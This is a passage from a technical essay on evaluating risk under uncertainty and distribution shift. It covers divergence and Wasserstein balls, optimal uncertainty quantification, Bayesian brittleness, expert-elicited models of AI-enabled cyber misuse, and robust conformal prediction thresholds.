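That limit is a general weakness of these sets. Suppose 1,000 observed losses all equal 1, as they would in 37% of samples from the distribution with the rare catastrophe. Reweighting them doesn't change their mean, so the worst-case risk is 1 at every radius. Likewise, a test without children can't measure how a model performs on children, however large the ball. The total variation distance, an f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, doesn't have this restriction. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and its ball can include distributions that give weight to outcomes with zero probability under F. In the two-group example, a total variation radius of 0.05 allows 5% of the cases to change from correct to wrong, so the worst-case error rate is 10.6%.

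### Known groups and subpopulations of a minimum size

When the groups are known, the analyst can limit each group's share of the data instead of using a divergence. The average loss is linear in the shares, so the worst mix lies at one of the limits. Without limits, the worst-case risk is the risk in the worst group, which is 20% here. This method is easy to explain to a user, who may know roughly how many hard cases to expect, but it does not account for groups that nobody recorded.

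Another approach covers unrecorded groups if they are large enough. It allows every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the reference distribution. Within such a subpopulation, no case can have a weight above 1/α. The worst choice gives that maximum weight to the highest losses until it has used up all the probability, so

worst-case risk = average of the worst fraction α of losses

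This is expected shortfall at the level 1 − α. So a bank that reports expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is also reporting the highest average loss in any subpopulation of at least 2.5%. Kuhn and colleagues describe a more general result, that every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions if it also meets a technical continuity condition. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of a pooled position never exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

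In the two-group example, the worst fifth of cases contains all 56 errors and 144 correct answers, an error rate of 28%. If the analyst can select cases only by group, the worst fifth is the hard group, which has an error rate of 20%.

| Set of plausible distributions | Worst error rate, cases reweighted freely | Worst error rate, only the mix of groups changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius 0.05 | 12.9% | 7.9% |
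| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.05 | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Subpopulations of at least one fifth | 28% | 20% |
| Chi-square, radius 0.28 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

In every row, the two columns differ by more than the first three rows differ from one another. The last row is a particular problem for anyone who wants a safe default. A developer who expects an even mix at worst, and so chooses a radius of 0.28, gets a worst case of 22.8% if the calculation reweights cases freely, while the true error rate at that mix is 11%.

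Which column to use depends on whether errors could become more common within a group. If most errors on routine cases come from one brand of scanner, a hospital that uses only that brand will see many more of them, and free reweighting covers this shift. But some errors are due to chance. A program that predicts fair coin tosses is wrong half the time, and the worst half of its predictions, chosen by outcome, are all wrong. No real population of fair coins would produce that error rate. Reweighting by outcome treats chance errors as if they came from a hidden group, so it can be far too pessimistic when outcomes are hard to predict. Reweighting only by recorded groups is too optimistic if the records miss a cause of error. Recording more causes of error brings the two results closer together.

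### Moving the cases

Rain blurs a camera's images of number plates but doesn't change how often the camera sees each plate. The test may contain no images quite like the blurred ones. For such shifts, analysts use a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable from F by moving cases an average distance of at most ρ.

The main bound takes one step to derive. Suppose that moving a case by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d. The number L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. If the cases move by ρ on average, the average loss can't rise by more than L × ρ, so

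worst-case risk ≤ mean + ρ × L

*Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2021) defines the distance equivalently as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages, taken over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This definition leads to the same conclusion. The bound on the risk is exact if, for instance, the loss keeps rising at the rate L in some direction in which cases can move without limit. Otherwise, the bound may be too high.

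Suppose each unit of blur raises a classifier's probability of error by at most half a percentage point. If images get at most 4 units blurrier on average, the error rate can rise by at most 2 points, from 5.6% to 7.6%. For the losses that all equal 1, distance is measured in the loss itself, so L is 1. A radius of 10 then allows an average loss as high as 11, and the ball includes distributions with the rare catastrophe that no reweighting could produce.

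The formula fails when the loss is discontinuous. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a tiny change in the input can flip a borderline case, so no finite L exists. We can count the borderline cases instead. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test cases are correct but become errors if they move by 0.1. Moving only these cases shifts the test set by an average distance of 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 and raises the error rate from 5.6% to 9.6%. So even a very small radius can allow a large increase in the error rate, depending on how many cases lie near the boundary.

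A Wasserstein radius also has units, which the analyst must choose. If the inputs include age and blood pressure, the analyst must decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of pressure. A divergence doesn't require this choice because it compares only probabilities, regardless of how similar the cases are.

Reweighting cases can be treated as a form of moving them. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) gives each case an extra coordinate that acts as its weight, then rewrites the worst case over an f-divergence ball as a problem of moving cases in this larger space, with constraints on averages. In practice, a user still has to judge whether the inputs themselves can change or only how often they occur.

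Lévy–Prokhorov balls allow both small changes to all cases and large changes to a few. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, define them with two numbers, a distance ε and a share ρ. A distribution G is in the ball if one can turn F into G while moving at most a share ρ of the probability further than ε. They prove that this is the same as a shift in two steps:

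1. Move every case by at most ε.
2. Replace a share of at most ρ of the cases with anything at all.

In the example with borderline cases, the first step, with ε = 0.1, raises the error rate to 9.6%. The second step, with ρ = 0.02, adds 2 percentage points, so the worst-case error rate is 11.6%.

These are the same small changes that the Prokhorov distance allows in Hampel's definition of robustness, but with separate limits on distance and share. As with Hampel's definition, if losses have no upper limit, even a tiny share ρ makes the worst-case average infinite, because the replaced cases can have any loss. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball is therefore useful for error rates, quantiles and capped losses, but not for an average of unlimited losses. In a Wasserstein ball, longer moves use up more of the allowed change, so such an average stays finite as long as L is finite.

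### Low-rank perturbations

A ball allows changes in every direction, and many of them may be unrealistic. For an electricity grid, the input could be a table of demand with a row for each region and a column for each hour. A heat wave raises demand across several regions on hot afternoons. It doesn't raise demand in one region at 3 a.m. and lower it next door. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, build this kind of structure into the set. They keep the model fixed and add to each input table a change of the form

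Z = U C Vᵀ

The columns of U are patterns across the table's rows, such as regions, and the columns of V are patterns across its columns, such as hours. All cases share U and V, while C determines how strongly each combination of patterns affects a particular case. With one pattern of each kind, the change in a cell is the product of the region's weight, the hour's weight and a number for that case.

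Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the changes with either a Wasserstein budget or a moment budget. The Wasserstein budget limits the average sum of the squared changes. The moment budget is a matrix that can allow larger changes when neighbouring cells move together. For both, they ask how much lower the worst-case risk is when the analyst considers only changes that fit the chosen patterns.

They tested this on 8,760 hourly rainfall maps with 80 × 80 cells. A simple model predicted average rainfall six hours ahead in 16 square blocks, and they used 730 later maps for evaluation. They set each budget so that, on the fitting data, the worst-case risk without pattern restrictions was twice the ordinary risk. Restricting changes to four patterns in each direction, chosen by their method, left the worst-case risk unchanged to numerical precision. Each change could then be described with 16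 numbers instead of 6,400, and under the moment budget the computation took 0.13 seconds instead of 67.

Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the data vary most, is a more obvious choice but did much worse. With four of these patterns in each direction, the calculation missed 94.3% of the increase in risk under the moment budget and 24.4% under the Wasserstein budget. Rainfall may vary greatly in ways that hardly affect the model's errors, so a stress test based on the largest past variations can miss the most harmful changes.

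The result is perfect partly because the model uses only the 16 block averages of each map. Zhu and colleagues note that, under the Wasserstein budget, a small set of patterns that preserves the full worst-case risk may not exist. Their method also chooses patterns by how much harm they do, whereas the heat-wave argument chooses them by how likely they are. A lower worst-case risk is a defect if the patterns are only a way to save computing time, but it is the reason for using them if they express real knowledge about which shifts can happen.

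### Two reasons for a radius

A radius can cover either sampling error or shift, and papers often use the same symbol for both.

A radius for sampling error follows from statistical theory. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the formula for data with m possible outcomes and n independent observations:

ρ = f″(1)/(2n) × the 1 − α quantile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom

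Here f″(1) is the second derivative of f at 1, and α is the accepted probability that the ball misses the true distribution. For the chi-square divergence, f″(1) is 1. With 1,000 cases, two outcomes (error or no error) and 95% confidence, the quantile is 3.84 and the radius is 3.84/2,000 = 0.0019. The worst-case error rate at that radius is 5.6% + √(2 × 0.0019 × 0.0529) = 7.0%, which equals the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval. A robust calculation with this radius therefore gives no more protection than the usual interval.

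The distance to an even mix is 0.28, about 146 times the sampling radius at 1,000 cases. With 100,000 cases the radius falls to 0.000019, while the distance stays the same. A developer who picks the radius by a statistical formula and then calls the result robust to shift makes the same mistake as one who asks for a larger test, because both account only for sampling error.

A radius that doesn't shrink is sometimes meant to guard against sampling error rather than shift. Kuhn and colleagues describe results in which a constant radius makes the probability of understating the risk fall exponentially as data accumulate. This is a stronger guarantee against sampling error, but it still assumes that the data come from the deployment distribution.

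The radius must also stay constant when the data contain errors. Xu and Zhang observe that if the data are contaminated, the sample mean and variance may not approach the true values however many observations one collects. If an audit finds that up to 2% of the test labels may be wrong, the error rate could be 7.6% instead of 5.6%. A larger test with the same faulty labelling would not reduce that difference, so the analyst needs a total variation radius of 0.02 at every sample size.

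The radius for shift has to be based on evidence about how deployment can differ from the test, because no formula in n gives it. Engineers may know a sensor's tolerance, which limits how far a reading can move. A user may name a specific scenario, such as an even mix of easy and hard cases, and the developer can then choose the smallest set that includes it. Records of earlier shifts also help. Suppose that at ten earlier sites the share of hard cases ranged from 12% to 35%. The mix furthest from the test's 20% is 35%, which has a chi-square distance of 0.07 and an error rate of 8.3%. If the next site is exchangeable with those ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its mix is further from the test's than any of theirs.

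This reasoning assumes that sites, rather than cases, are exchangeable, and there are far fewer data to support that assumption. It is still better than choosing a round number for the radius, because a reader can check whether the new site resembles the old ones. Some methods estimate the radius from validation data, and others find the smallest radius that would overturn a conclusion. Critics object that any choice of radius is arbitrary.

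The worst-case risk is itself an estimate from a finite test, so a complete calculation has to cover both kinds of error. At an even mix, the estimated error rate is 11%, with a 95% interval from about 8.2% to 13.8%. This interval is twice as wide as the one for the test's own mix, because half the weight in the estimate now falls on the 200 hard cases. With 100,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 10.7% and 11.3%, but the error rate is still about double the original estimate of 5.6%.

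## Risk models whose input probabilities are uncertain

The worst-case error rates so far were based on a test set in which the loss on each case was known. Many risks have no such record, such as the risk of a crash for an aircraft that has not flown yet. In such cases, analysts build a risk model, which computes the risk from inputs such as failure rates, attack frequencies and repair costs. They usually give each input a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from all the distributions many times and computes the output for each draw. They may have enough evidence to estimate a rough average for each input, but they often have too little to determine the shape of the distributions or how the inputs depend on each other, and both can change the computed risk a great deal.

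### A known mean and an unknown shape

Suppose a storm cuts power to 10% of a town's households on average, and the town can cope unless the share reaches 50%. An analyst might model the share with a Beta(1, 9) distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. This distribution has a mean of 0.1, and its density falls as the share rises. The probability that the share reaches 0.5 is then 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%.

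If the analyst knows only the mean, Markov's inequality, used earlier for the airline's long delays, gives an upper limit of 0.1/0.5 = 20% on the probability that a storm cuts off at least half the households. In the worst case, 20% of storms cut off exactly half the households and the rest cut off nobody. The lowest possible probability is 0, since every storm might cut off exactly 10%.

More information narrows the range, but slowly. If the analyst also knows that the density never increases, as with Beta(1, 9), the highest possible probability is 10%. If the analyst instead knows that the variance equals that of Beta(1, 9), the highest is 4.9%. That is still 25 times the original figure, although the distribution that gives it has the same mean and variance as Beta(1, 9).

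### Optimal uncertainty quantification

Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this calculation into a general method. A system has a response function f, which turns inputs into an outcome, and a distribution μ of those inputs. The analyst may know neither exactly. Let 𝒜 contain every pair (f, μ) that fits the known physics, data and expert judgement. The method computes two numbers:

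L = lowest probability of failure over all pairs in 𝒜

U = highest probability of failure over all pairs in 𝒜

The system is safe if U is no higher than the acceptable probability of failure, and unsafe if L is above it. Otherwise the information is not enough to tell which, because 𝒜 contains both safe and unsafe possibilities. Owhadi and colleagues list acceptable probabilities as different as 5% for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mines and one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic events in aviation.

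Here the response function can vary as well as the distributions, whereas the sets in the previous section contained only distributions. The search for the worst case still often reduces to a small problem, for the same reason that the worst storm distribution needed only two values. Suppose the inputs are independent and the analyst knows only a limit on the mean outcome. If the analyst fixes the response function and the distributions of all inputs except one, the probability of failure and the mean outcome are both linear in the remaining distribution, so the search can be limited to distributions on at most two values. The same argument applies to each input in turn. With three inputs, the search needs only two values and one weight for each, or nine numbers. Each further constraint on an average can add one more value per input.

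*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (2019) extends the method to quantiles. To find the highest possible 95% quantile, one computes the lowest possible probability of staying at or below each threshold, then finds the threshold where that probability reaches 95%. In the storm example, Beta(1, 9) has a 95% quantile of 28% of households. With only the mean known, the quantile can be 100%, because a 10% chance of losing every household fits the same mean.

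### The hypervelocity-impact example

Owhadi and colleagues tested the method on a steel ball, 1.778 mm across, fired at a steel plate. The inputs are the plate's thickness (1.524 to 2.667 mm), the angle of impact (0 to 30 degrees from head-on) and the speed (2.1 to 2.8 km/s). A formula fitted to 56 experiments predicts the area of the hole. They counted a shot that makes no hole as a failure, as a gunner would. They assumed that the inputs are independent and that the mean hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm².

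| What the analyst knows, besides the limits on the mean area | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| How far each input alone can change the area, using a standard inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, using the best possible bound | 43.7% |
| The formula for the area | 37.9% |
| The formula and a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| The formula and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
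| The formula and an angle of exactly 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| The formula and uniform distributions for all three inputs | 3.8% |

The first two rows use the same information, so the difference of almost 23 percentage points comes only from the looseness of McDiarmid's inequality. Assuming uniform distributions, a common default, lowers the highest failure probability from 37.9% to 3.8% without any evidence that the inputs are uniform. Owhadi and colleagues stress that this second gap reflects missing information, and that 37.9% is the best bound for someone who doesn't know the distributions.

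In the worst case, all shots hit head-on at 2.289 km/s, the speed at which the ball just fails to pierce the thickest plate. The plate has its minimum thickness in 62.1% of shots and its maximum thickness in the other 37.9%. According to the formula, each hole in a thin plate has an area of about 8.85 mm², so the mean area is 0.621 × 8.85 ≈ 5.5 mm², the lowest allowed. Slanted shots would make smaller holes in the thin plates, so more shots would have to pierce the plate to keep the mean at 5.5 mm².

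So narrowing the range of angles around head-on would not reduce the bound, but better knowledge of the thickness would. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, including Sobol indices, usually gives some weight to every input that affects the output, whereas a worst-case bound can be completely independent of some of those inputs. Suppose two independent inputs can change an outcome by at most 10 and 4 units respectively, and failure means exceeding the mean by 6. The highest possible probability of failure is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and it stays at 40% if the second input's effect shrinks from 4 to 0.

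The bounds can also help choose which experiment to run. For each possible experiment, Owhadi and colleagues computed the widest interval from L to U that its result could leave, and chose the experiment for which that interval was narrowest. In the plate example, this meant measuring the variance of the thickness first and then the mean.

A computer search produced the 37.9% figure, and there is no proof that this is the true maximum. The distribution it found is possible, so the maximum is at least 37.9%, but if the search missed a worse distribution, the figure makes the system look safer than it is. Caution also costs money. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic* (2022), which applies the method to ballistic impacts with a known response function, points out that tighter bounds make certification more economical.

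Direct testing avoids assumptions about the distribution's shape but is impractical for very rare failures. Using a general inequality, Owhadi and colleagues estimate that confirming a failure probability of one in a billion would take around 10¹⁸ random samples. If no failures occurred, about 3 billion samples would be enough for 95% confidence, but that is still far too many for most physical tests. The samples would also have to come from the deployment distribution.

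### Dependence between inputs

Suppose a burglar must get past a fence and then a lock, and succeeds at each on 10% of attempts. If the two successes are independent, the burglar gets past both on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. With the same separate success rates, that figure could be 10% if one skill defeats both, or 0% if they require different skills that never occur together.

Longer chains make the range wider. If ten steps each succeed 80% of the time and are independent, they all succeed 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of the time. If they may depend on each other in any way, that probability can lie anywhere from 0% to 80%. An analyst can avoid assuming independence by estimating each step's probability given success at all the earlier steps. The product of these conditional probabilities equals the probability that every step succeeds, however the steps depend on each other, but they are harder to estimate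 than separate rates.

Errors in the input probabilities can also depend on each other. Suppose two equally credible experts assess the ten steps, and one gives every step 90% while the other gives every step 70%. Averaging their estimates first gives 80% per step and 10.7% for the chain. Computing the chain separately for each expert gives 34.9% and 2.8%, which average 18.8%. The second calculation is right if one of the experts is correct about the whole chain, because the 80% estimate is then either too high for every step or too low for every step.

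Dependence doesn't always matter this much. In the plate example, the formula's largest possible hole is about 9.5 mm², so at least 5.5/9.5 = 58% of shots must succeed to reach the mean of 5.5 mm². Dropping the assumption of independence therefore raises the highest failure probability only from 37.9% to 42%, whereas the assumed shapes changed it by a factor of ten.

### Inputs to stochastic simulations

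A simulation of a bank, hospital or data centre draws from the same input distribution repeatedly, for example once per customer, so its output is a nonlinear function of that distribution. Suppose a queue becomes a problem only when two slow customers arrive in a row. This happens for 1% of pairs if 10% of customers are slow, and for 4% if 20% are slow. Extrapolating from the slope at 10% would give 3% instead. The argument that a few values are enough depends on linearity, so it does not apply here.

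Ghosh and Lam (2019), in *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*, developed a method for this case. The analyst states what is known about each input, such as its mean or its distance from a reference distribution, and then searches for the worst distributions:

1. Draw a random collection of possible values for each input, and give each value a starting probability.
2. Run the simulation and use the results to estimate how the output would change if each value became slightly more likely.
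3. Move some probability in the direction that raises the output most, while still respecting the constraints.
4. Repeat until further changes no longer help.

Because the output is curved, the search can stop at a distribution that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Running the search from several starting points reduces this risk.

The more common approach is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible parameter values, and updates it with data to get a posterior. The simulation then runs many times with parameters drawn from the posterior. This shows how uncertainty about the parameters affects the output, but the analyst usually keeps the family of distributions fixed.

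Suppose 100 service times average 5 minutes, none exceeds 30 minutes, and the analyst assumes an exponential distribution. The data are then compatible with a mean between about 4.1 and 6.1 minutes, and the chance that a customer takes more than 30 minutes is between 0.07% and 0.8%. Without the exponential assumption, the same data are compatible with a chance of up to 3%. The first range is narrower because it relies on the assumed shape of the distribution at times that nobody has observed.

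More data don't necessarily correct the choice of a wrong family of distributions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe an analyst who fits a normal distribution to data from some other distribution. As the data accumulate, the posterior converges on the correct mean and standard deviation. But the true probability of an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean can be 14 million times the probability under the fitted normal distribution. They concede that an observer would soon notice data that abnormal. A distribution that looks normal in the middle and has moderately heavier tails is much harder to detect.

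### Bayesian brittleness

An analyst who worries about the prior can repeat the calculation for every similar prior and report the range of answers. This works well when there are few possible outcomes. For example, suppose a bag holds 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 1 / (1 + 101/1,024), or 91%. Miscounting the coins by two changes this by less than a percentage point.

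For continuous measurements, Owhadi and colleagues found that the range can include almost every possible answer. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) give a precise version of the result for the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. They fix the data and the prior distribution of the first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵏ), and count every prior that gives the moments this distribution as close. As the measurements become more precise, the lowest posterior estimate of the mean approaches 0 and the highest approaches 1, however large k is and however many data points there are.

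Another version starts with an ordinary model and counts a second model as close if its distributions are within a small total variation or Prokhorov distance of the original ones. It assumes that the probability of any interval around a data point shrinks to zero as the interval does. If the measurements are precise enough, the second model can then lead to almost any conclusion, however close it has to be to the first.

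An example with a single measurement of 0.5 shows how this happens. The original model has a parameter θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and higher values of θ put more probability near 1. Its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. A second model is the same, except that every distribution with θ below 0.999 has a narrow gap around 0.5 where the density falls to a billionth of its original value. The gap can be so narrow that the two models are practically identical before the measurement. But after a measurement precise enough to fall entirely inside the gap, the distributions with θ above 0.999 fit the data about a thousand times better overall, even though they had only 0.1% of the prior probability. The posterior estimate jumps to nearly 1. A gap in the other distributions would move it to nearly 0.

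The distances used here limit absolute changes in probability, whereas Bayes' theorem depends on ratios. A precise measurement has a tiny probability under every model, so a tiny absolute change can multiply or divide that probability by a billion.

The theorem shows that closeness in total variation or Prokhorov distance can't rule out wild conclusions. One objection is that nobody would build a model with a gap exactly where the data will fall. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst priors in any Bayesian sensitivity analysis depend on the data, so rejecting them for this reason would mean rejecting the whole approach. They also argue that such priors are not isolated and become more numerous as data accumulate. This answer is sound as a defence of the theorem, but an analyst chooses the model before seeing the data, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary modelling errors lead to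 wild conclusions.

Using less precise observations removes much of the problem. If the gap is 0.001 wide and the instrument reports only that the value is between 0.45 and 0.55, the gap removes about 1% of the probability of that report, and the posterior barely changes. Real instruments have limited precision, but the user must still be confident that the model is accurate at that level of precision.

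A stricter notion of closeness also helps. If two models never differ by more than 1% in the probability they assign to an observation, the gap cannot occur. This protection weakens with more data, because over 1,000 independent observations the differences can multiply to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, a factor of about 21,000. Owhadi and colleagues see a general conflict between learning and robustness. If every distribution in the model made the data equally probable, the posterior would be perfectly stable, but only because the data would leave the prior unchanged.

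Some methods limit how much the data can reduce uncertainty. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2019) condition on the data being close to the observed values, not exactly equal to them. For one measure of closeness, this is approximately equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α expresses trust in the model. With α = 100, 10,000 observations have about the weight of 99. The posterior therefore does not become almost certain as data accumulate, which is appropriate if the model is only roughly right, but the analyst must choose α.

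### Quantitative models of AI misuse

In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI published risk models that depend heavily on expert judgement, because few data exist on the harm that criminals cause with AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model,

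annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network. Experts estimate each step's probability given success at the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent. If an expert mistakenly gives an unconditional probability, the product can be wrong when that step depends on earlier ones.

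The experts first see a baseline without useful AI help. They then estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor and difficulty level, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They can revise their answers after a group discussion.

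A computer fits a Beta distribution to each set of answers about a probability, and a PERT distribution to each set about a quantity, such as the number of attackers. The PERT is a version of the Beta with a chosen minimum a, peak m and maximum b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, computes the damage and repeats. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves some of the dependence between errors, as in the example of the two experts and the ten steps.

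The shape of the fitted distribution can matter as much as the best guess. Suppose the number of attackers has a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 60. A PERT distribution with these values has a mean of 17.5, and the probability of 50 or more attackers is about 0.07%. Under another distribution with the same range and mean, that probability could be 28%.

In the models' estimates, AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise it considerably further. The increase comes mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

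In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. This may be partly an artefact of how the effect of AI was estimated. People supplied those estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small businesses. The estimates for the other eight came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts. In its estimates, AI tools caused some attackers extra trouble, but the ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. In the PERT example, keeping the best guess at 10 but lowering the maximum from 60 to 20 reduces the mean from 17.5 to 10.8, a drop of 38%.

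The choice of experts made an even larger difference. In the one model that both groups assessed, the nine human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The agreement on probabilities is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because neither group had real outcomes to compare its estimates with.

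Murray and colleagues ran one small check on expert review of the baseline figures. They falsified three of a model's twelve probabilities before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who disputed all three. This shows that the expert could spot those errors, but not that the remaining figures were accurate.

Their sensitivity analysis uses Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of annual damage would change, on average, if one factor became known. Sobol indices measure only the effect on variance. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so annual damage would remain uncertain even if any one of them were known. Because delta is calculated from the fitted distributions, it can show which factor deserves more research, but not whether a Beta or PERT distribution was the wrong choice.

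| Assumption | Treatment in the cyber-misuse models |
|---|---|
| Value of each factor | Varies within each expert's fitted distribution |
| Choice of expert | Varies within the panel, but not beyond it |
| AI capability | Varies with the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve |
| Shape of the distributions | Fixed as Beta or PERT |
| Dependence between factors | Mostly fixed, apart from shared experts, shared benchmark scores and conditional probabilities |
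| Structure of the attack | Fixed, and every included step must succeed |
| Attackers' access to AI | Fixed as unrestricted |
| Defenders' response | Fixed, with no new defences |

Murray and colleagues discuss many of these limits. They note, for instance, that more people may attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed, but the models don't link the two. They also say the estimates describe uncertainty about average damage and probably understate the total if rare attacks cause extreme losses. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

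They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but suggest that comparisons and directions of change may already be useful. Comparisons are safer when an error affects both sides equally, for example when the baseline number of attackers is double what it should be in every scenario. But the human and simulated experts differed on the size of the increase, and the narrower ranges could even turn an increase into a decrease. A ranking of scenarios therefore needs checking with other experts and other distributions before anyone relies on it.

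### Official guidance on uncertain inputs

Some of these checks appear in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), in which the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to test how small changes in inputs and parameters affect a model's output, and to vary several inputs together to reveal interactions. They also recommended testing extreme values. These checks would reveal an unstable model, but a bank could slightly vary the parameters of a Beta distribution and never discover that a distribution with the same mean but another shape gives a probability of failure 100 times higher.

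In its guidance on uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment (NUREG-1855), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, about the model, and about what the model leaves out. It also asks analysts to account for dependence between failure rates estimated from the same data, since treating them as independent can understate the risk.

Guidance on AI is less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), to document how far a system's performance generalizes beyond the conditions of its development and to record risks they can't measure. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers express the most serious risks as scores, matrices or probability distributions. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in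 the assessment, but doesn't prescribe how to calculate it. A developer could base the margin on the spread of a Monte Carlo simulation or on the highest risk over a set of plausible inputs. In the storm example, the first approach could use a failure probability of 0.2% and the second could use 20%.

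## Prediction sets that keep their coverage when data shift

Like risk estimates, prediction sets need a safety margin when data shift. Split conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only for exchangeable data. In the earlier example, a 90% set covered just 81% of cases once half of them were hard. A stricter approach requires 90% coverage under every distribution considered plausible. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this without changing the model or the score. It raises only the threshold, so each prediction set includes more outcomes.

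### From shifted data to shifted scores

Whether a prediction set contains the true outcome depends only on the case's score, which is a single number even when the case has thousands of inputs. This makes the problem much easier. Suppose a shift gives each case a weight h, its new probability divided by its old one. The weight of a score is then the average weight of the cases that have it. Because f is convex, f of an average is never more than the average of f, so the scores shift by no more than the data did. This result, called the data-processing inequality, also holds for coarser summaries, such as whether the set contains the true outcome.

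In the two-group example, moving to an even mix shifts the data by a chi-square distance of 0.28. Coverage of the 90% set falls from 90% to 81%, so covered cases have an average weight of 81/90 = 0.9 and missed cases have an average weight of 19/10 = 1.9. The chi-square distance based only on the split between covered and missed cases is 0.9 × ½ × 0.1² + 0.1 × ½ × 0.9² = 0.045, so most of the shift has no effect on coverage.

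### The worst-case quantile

Let β be the share of reference cases with scores at or below some threshold, and z the share after a shift. The cheapest way to reduce coverage from β to z is to give every covered case the weight z/β and every missed case the weight (1 − z)/(1 − β), since uneven weights within either group can only add to the divergence. A shift within radius ρ can therefore reduce coverage to z exactly when

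β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the first term is (z − β)²/(2β) and the second is (z − β)²/(2(1 − β)). They add up to (z − β)²/(2β(1 − β)), so the lowest possible coverage is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

or zero if this is negative. Cauchois and colleagues print this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but without the factor ½ the root should be √(ρβ(1 − β)). Anyone who combines the printed formula with that definition gets wider sets than necessary.

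At the usual threshold, β is 0.9, and coverage can fall to 0.9 − √(0.1 × 0.09) = 80.5% within a radius of 0.05. To keep coverage at 90%, β must satisfy g(β) = 0.9. Squaring gives (β − 0.9)² = 0.1 × β(1 − β), and the larger solution is 0.961. The threshold therefore has to rise from the 90% quantile of the scores to about the 96.1% quantile. The set then misses 3.9% of reference cases, and the worst shift makes those cases 2.6 times as common, which raises the miss rate to 10%.

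This higher level depends only on α, f and ρ, not on the model, the score or the data, so a robust 90% set at this radius is an ordinary 96.1% set.

| Set of plausible distributions | Percentile for 90% coverage | Fewest held-out cases for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution only | 90th | 9 |
| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 95th | 19 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.05 | 96.1th | 25 |
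| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.05 | 96.9th | 31 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.28 | 98.6th | 73 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.5 | 99.2th | 118 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.5 | 99.97th | about 3,800 |

For total variation, the condition above reduces to |z − β| ≤ ρ. Coverage can therefore fall by at most the radius ρ, so the level rises by ρ to compensate.

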